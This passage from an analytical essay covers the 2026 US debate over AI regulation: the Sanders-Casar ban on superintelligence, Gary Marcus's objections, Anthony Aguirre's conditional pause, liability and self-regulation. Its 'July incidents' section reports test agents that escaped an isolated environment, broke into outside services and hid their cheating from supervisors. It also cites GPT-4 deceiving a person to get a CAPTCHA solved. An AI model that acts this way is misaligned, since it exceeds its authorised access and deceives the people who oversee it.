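Skeptics and AI ethics critics had asked for several of the other principles years earlier. Companies would have to describe honestly what their systems can and cannot do, and would be liable for misrepresentations. Before releasing chatbots, they would have to test them, as drug makers test drugs, for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts. Marcus had proposed an FDA-style review in 2023. Companies would also have to label AI-generated material that people could mistake for human work. The DAIR authors had called for similar labels when they rejected the pause letter.

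In Sunstein's examples of incompletely theorized agreement, everybody accepts the same rule for their own reasons, but the declaration works partly by offering different rules to different people. A union might sign because of the principles on jobs and a church because of those on families, even if neither cares much about self-improving AI. A package like this can attract more supporters than any single rule, but it doesn't show which parts they would defend once legislators started cutting it. The institute's polling doesn't show this either. The most popular principle, that humanity must remain in control of AI, had 83 percent agreement, but people can agree with it without supporting any particular law.

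### The July incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later acknowledged that the agents had gained access to four other services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that Claude models under test had entered the real systems of three organizations without permission. Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after a mistake in a test's setup gave the model internet access.

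The OpenAI case was the most alarming. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand agents took part, looking for answers that would help them complete an assignment. They tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their human supervisors' instructions.

Marcus treated the incident mainly as a company's failure. In his September essay on liability, he called it part of OpenAI's "string of security incidents" and complained that the Trump administration had done nothing about them. The columnist Michael Hiltzik likewise blamed the people who had disabled the agents' safeguards. Advocates concerned about catastrophic risk emphasized the agents more. Anthony Aguirre, now president of the Future of Life Institute, told Scripps News that the companies thought they had their systems under control until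 "rogue agents" broke out of one company and into another.

Neither reading fully explains the incidents. Meta's mistake explains how its model reached the internet, and better security might have prevented all of these break-ins. But poor security doesn't explain why OpenAI's agents tried to conceal what they were doing. A skeptic can deny that the agents had anything like human intentions, but a company still has to guard against programs that hide their behavior. The agents were trying to get answers to an assignment, though, not power over people. The incidents are good evidence that companies can lose control of systems they are testing, but much weaker evidence that those systems would try to take over the world.

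The 2026 incidents are also hard to reconcile with the view that AI agents were too unreliable to accomplish much, as is GPT-6 Astra's performance on unfamiliar puzzles that September. The sponsors of the proposed ban went further. In a release reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, they claimed that AI can create viruses never seen before and automate research into smarter AI.

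Marcus responded to Astra by arguing that an impressive score doesn't show that a system will be robust in open-ended work. That is still a reasonable point about most jobs. An airline can't use an agent that books the right flight only some of the time. Hacking is different, because an attacker with a thousand agents may need only one to find a way in. A system that is too unreliable for employers to use can therefore still be dangerous to other people. This fits Marcus's old warning about mediocre AI better than it fits the view that weak systems do little harm.

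His main policy views did not depend on AI staying weak. He asked for a federal AI agency in 2023, when he thought chatbots were poor, and again in September 2026, when he thought Astra was impressive. Both times he distrusted the companies and wanted independent experts to check their products. Astra's greater capability gave him another reason to want the agency. A skeptic who opposed regulation only because AI couldn't do much would have had to rethink that position.

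### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 and introduced it on September 23. In between, Sanders and Bannon took part in a "pro-human assembly" that Aguirre convened in Washington.

The bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, so its scope depends on how that word is defined. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. This was closer to the usual meaning of AGI than of superintelligence. Their September 23 release defined it more narrowly, as a system that "exceeds" human performance across most domains.

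A system could also qualify by being capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity, even if it did not outperform people at most things. A model that wrote poetry badly but could plan and carry out a devastating attack might count.

The other main provision would pause advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Developers would then have to submit plans to the department before developing a system and get its approval before releasing the system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department, advised by a board of scientists, would monitor the most advanced systems and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting a command to shut down.

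Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify its own functions. In Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he says the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better versions of itself without human input.

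This part could affect developers much sooner than the ban on superintelligence. GPT-4 deceived a person into solving a CAPTCHA for it in 2023, so a literal reading of "deceive humans" would cover a model that was three years old when Casar spoke. Officials would presumably have to set a minimum level of deception or else ban a large share of existing chatbots, and much of the bill's practical effect would depend on the level they chose.

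Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The government could also force a company to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use tools such as export controls to stop others from building it.

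The sponsors argued partly from distrust of the industry, much as Marcus had in 2024. According to MeriTalk, Sanders's office said that major AI companies had promised to halt or pause if their technology became hard to operate safely or advanced beyond their safeguards, but that none had taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. Casar told reporters that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

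Some employees of those companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) also quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who thought catastrophe was the most likely result of the current path. He said a ban would be a good change "for the foreseeable future", which supports a long ban but not necessarily a permanent one.

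The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump opposed any such limit and told the United Nations that he wanted to encourage superintelligence. He had also decided that government documents should say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because he thought "artificial" sounded fake. Under that usage, a ban on superintelligence would apply to all AI, including simple tools such as spam filters.

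### Marcus's objections to the ban

Marcus (2026) published his objections in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* on September 3, when the sponsors had released a summary but not the full text. He praised Sanders and Casar for putting a proposal on paper, and repeated that the country needed an AI agency and might need a temporary pause, perhaps even one lasting "a number of years". But he called a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI "too broad" and thought it would guarantee that the United States fell behind.

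Zvi Mowshowitz had pointed out the previous year that people who think nobody will build superintelligence soon should lose very little from a ban on it. That is true of a temporary ban, but a permanent one also covers whatever methods researchers discover in 30 years. A critic who thinks language models are a dead end can therefore still object to closing off everything that might come after them. Marcus has never said that very advanced AI is impossible or undesirable.

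The word "unilateral" was fair, because American companies would have to stop at once, whether or not China agreed to anything. However, the bill would also make a worldwide ban a goal of American foreign policy. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

Marcus also called the bill naive about benchmarking. Enforcing the bill as first summarized would have required someone to decide when a system matched people across a broad range of tasks. Marcus denied that Astra was AGI despite its excellent scores, but a prosecutor might have used the same scores to argue that it was illegal. The September 23 wording set a higher bar, but officials would still need tests to tell whether a system had met it.

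He also feared that authoritarians could "play games with the rules". He didn't explain how, but a likely example is in the first summary, which counted "undermining the U.S. government" as a way for AI to disempower humanity. A hostile official might have applied that phrase to a chatbot that helped people organize protests. The September 23 release mentions only overthrowing the federal government.

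Finally, Marcus complained that the bill paid too much attention to "hypothetical future risks" and neglected current ones. This is true of the ban, which does nothing about discrimination, misinformation or deepfakes. The complaint is less convincing for the whole bill, because the new department would deal with unauthorized cyberattacks, and AI systems had already carried some out that summer. Marcus had also supported SB 1047 in 2024 despite a similar complaint that it was too narrow. He accepted an incomplete bill then because he saw no serious alternative, and in 2026 he thought he had one.

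Some advocates who fear an AI catastrophe were also unwilling to endorse the permanent ban, so the disagreement did not simply divide them from the skeptics. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but that Congress needed "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping.

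### The conditional pause

Marcus liked an alternative from Aguirre, the head of the institute behind the declaration. Under Aguirre's wording, which Marcus reprints, companies could keep developing narrow AI tools, as well as systems that they reasonably expected to be well below the current frontier in writing software, cyber abilities and autonomy. They could build systems of "greater combined intelligence, generality, and autonomy" only after convincing a competent outside body, to a high standard of proof, that they had "sufficient alignment, control, and oversight".

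Suppose a company wants to train a model that writes better software, and works longer without supervision, than any existing one. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the company would have to wait for the new department to write its rules, then submit a plan, develop the model and seek approval to release it. If the model would exceed people in most domains, the bill would prohibit it regardless of any evidence that it was safe. Under Aguirre's wording, the company could begin as soon as it had convinced the authority, however capable the model was likely to be. Marcus thought this would give companies an incentive to meet a high standard and would encourage important research. A permanent ban gives them no such incentive, because only Congress could lift it.

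Aguirre's condition is also easier to meet than the one in his institute's own declaration. His would require a developer to satisfy one authority about one system. The declaration would keep the prohibition in place until scientists broadly agreed and the public strongly approved, which no single company can bring about.

Aguirre's pause might still last a long time. Marcus has said that nobody can really align language models. If he is right, a company that relies on them could not honestly show "sufficient alignment", and an honest authority would have to refuse approval. For that company, the conditional pause would work much like a ban until somebody found a better method. That would probably suit Marcus, who has argued for years that the field needs one, and it would suit catastrophic-risk advocates because it would delay larger models. The two sides would be more likely to quarrel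 if the authority approved a system, since they might disagree about how much proof is enough.

The wording does not resolve some of Marcus's other objections. Officials would still have to measure "combined intelligence, generality, and autonomy", which is at least as hard as comparing a system with people. A company could also avoid review by understating how capable it expected a model to be.

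A clearer advantage of Aguirre's proposal is that its authority would be independent. Sanders and Casar would create a cabinet department, whose head the president can normally fire. Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Under a president with that opinion, a department might approve nearly everything, or only what his friends wanted to build. An independent authority is also open to pressure, but a president would have less direct control over it.

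Aguirre's proposal amounted to a license to develop advanced AI, similar to what Altman had requested at a Senate hearing in 2023. At that hearing, Marcus had proposed a review before companies deployed AI widely. By September 2026, he was willing to support a review before they built the most capable systems. This brought him closer to catastrophic-risk advocates, though it wasn't a complete change of mind, since he had already signed a letter asking for a six-month pause. He promised more detail in an article with Cal Newport, the computer scientist who had accused AI companies of "doom trolling".

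### Liability and self-regulation

Two weeks later, Marcus was arguing with people who wanted far less regulation than Sanders did. In an interview, the investor Joe Lonsdale had called for AI companies to be liable for the damage they cause but had also attacked regulation. David Sacks, who had supported the 2025 moratorium on state laws, shared the interview online. Marcus agreed with Lonsdale about liability but replied that commercial aviation needs both lawsuits and rules, including rules about aircraft design, and that AI does too.

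He went too far when he wrote that without the right regulation, "liability is pointless". People can already sue companies for negligence, and in 2024 he had relied on a law professor's point that AI developers already owed a duty of care. He made a better argument in his 2023 testimony, that courts are slow and the law has gaps. The entrepreneur Mark Cuban added in a reply to Sacks that somebody has to write new liability laws for AI or work out how the old ones apply. Relying on liability therefore still means trusting lawmakers.

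Senator Josh Hawley, who had suggested to Marcus in 2023 that lawsuits might be enough, had since become an ally, and Marcus now called him a firm champion of both liability and regulation. Hawley was annoyed that AI executives were warning of the end of the world while seeking an exemption from antitrust law, and he asked why Congress didn't make them liable for what their bots did.

On September 29, Trump met leading technology executives at the White House, and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Marcus told PBS News the same day that self-regulation was "not enough". On October 5, in an interview that Moriarty reported for Fox Business, he made the same criticism of the White House's approach, saying that letting companies police themselves left infrastructure vulnerable.

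Two weeks before the accord, House Speaker Mike Johnson had made the usual argument for self-regulation, that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write rules than the people building the technology. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, answered that by this reasoning Congress could never regulate medicine, energy or airplanes. He wrote that members don't need a computer science degree to see that companies should be able to turn off an AI that goes rogue. Johnson was right that legislators need technical help, but they can get it from people who don't sell the product, as Marcus had argued in 2023.

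### Distrust of the companies that ask for rules

Altman, Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for more safeguards that September. This put critics of the industry in an odd position, because they had been saying some of the same things for years. Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, told Common Dreams that the warnings deserved attention but that nobody should trust the executives to write the rules. Greer said Congress should act, but should listen to independent experts, researchers and the communities that AI affects most. This position avoids the common mistake of opposing a rule only because a company supports it.

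Representative Ro Khanna, who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047 in 2024, took a similar line. In September 2026, he wanted the public to make the rules and to hold people in the industry accountable through civil and criminal liability. He also called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. His two positions are not strictly inconsistent, since he could oppose one bill and want another, but his support would have been useful to SB 1047's backers in 2024.

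Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and entrepreneur at the University of Washington, also agreed with Max Tegmark, a prominent catastrophic-risk advocate, that governments should regulate AI. The columnist Rikki Schlott, who moderated a conversation between the two and wrote about it for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls Etzioni an optimist and Tegmark a doomer. Tegmark had just hosted the assembly where Sanders and Bannon appeared. Etzioni said he was "terrified" of what democracies do when fear drives them to regulate something they don't understand, and that he worried more about human stupidity than about artificial intelligence. The two did agree, but only in a limited way, because saying that AI should be regulated leaves open nearly every question on which they might differ.

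Distrust of AI companies also divided people who fear an AI catastrophe. In November, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of them published the "MisAnthropic Statement". They accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to advance its commercial and political ambitions, and condemned its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". According to Dossier, the signers include Tegmark, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the leaders of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

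The accusation resembles what skeptics had been saying about extinction warnings. Marcus wrote in his "own goal" essay that such warnings had helped the companies, and now some of the best-known people who issue them accused Anthropic of profiting from its reputation for taking the danger seriously. They objected that Anthropic kept building a technology it considered dangerous, but they didn't concede that the danger was exaggerated. A skeptic could agree that the company exploits its reputation and still think its warnings are mostly hype.

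Dossier's article is an opinion piece hostile to both sides. It argues that Anthropic and the signers both want to take power from ordinary people and give it to a central authority, and it recommends open models instead. It cites a MIRI proposal for an international agreement that would move AI chips into declared facilities, monitor their use and restrict some research. Narayanan and Kapoor make a much more careful version of this objection when they warn that efforts to contain superintelligence would concentrate power. The article overlooks the signers' point that an unregulated company can also gather too much power.

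### Support for each measure

By the end of 2026, skeptics and catastrophic-risk advocates agreed most on measures that make companies accountable to outsiders and least on measures that stop research altogether. The table also includes some people from neither group whose support or opposition affected the debate.

| Measure | Supporters and their grounds | Objections and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Marcus and Hawley: companies should answer for the damage they cause. Pro-Human Declaration: developers should answer for defects, poor safety controls and false claims about ability. Lonsdale: liability is preferable to regulation. | Marcus: lawsuits are slow and existing law has gaps, so liability can't replace regulation. |
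| Independent audits | Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo and their co-authors: nobody has solved alignment, so outsiders should test models. Arnold and Toner: companies mostly test their own systems. | Marcus: voluntary checks under a system of self-regulation are not enough. |
| AI agency | Marcus: independent experts should examine products and monitor them after release. Sanders and Casar: a federal department should approve advanced systems. | Hawley in 2023: industries usually capture their regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor: several competing regulators are safer than one. |
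| Conditional pause | Aguirre: developers should show that they can control a system before they build it. Marcus: companies would have a standard to meet, and research could continue. | Narayanan and Kapoor, on licensing in general: it would concentrate power and be hard to enforce. |
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | Sanders, Casar and some employees of AI companies: people might lose control of it, with catastrophic results. | Marcus: it is too broad and would leave the United States behind. Steinhauser: Congress needs a more measured approach. Trump: the country should encourage superintelligence. |
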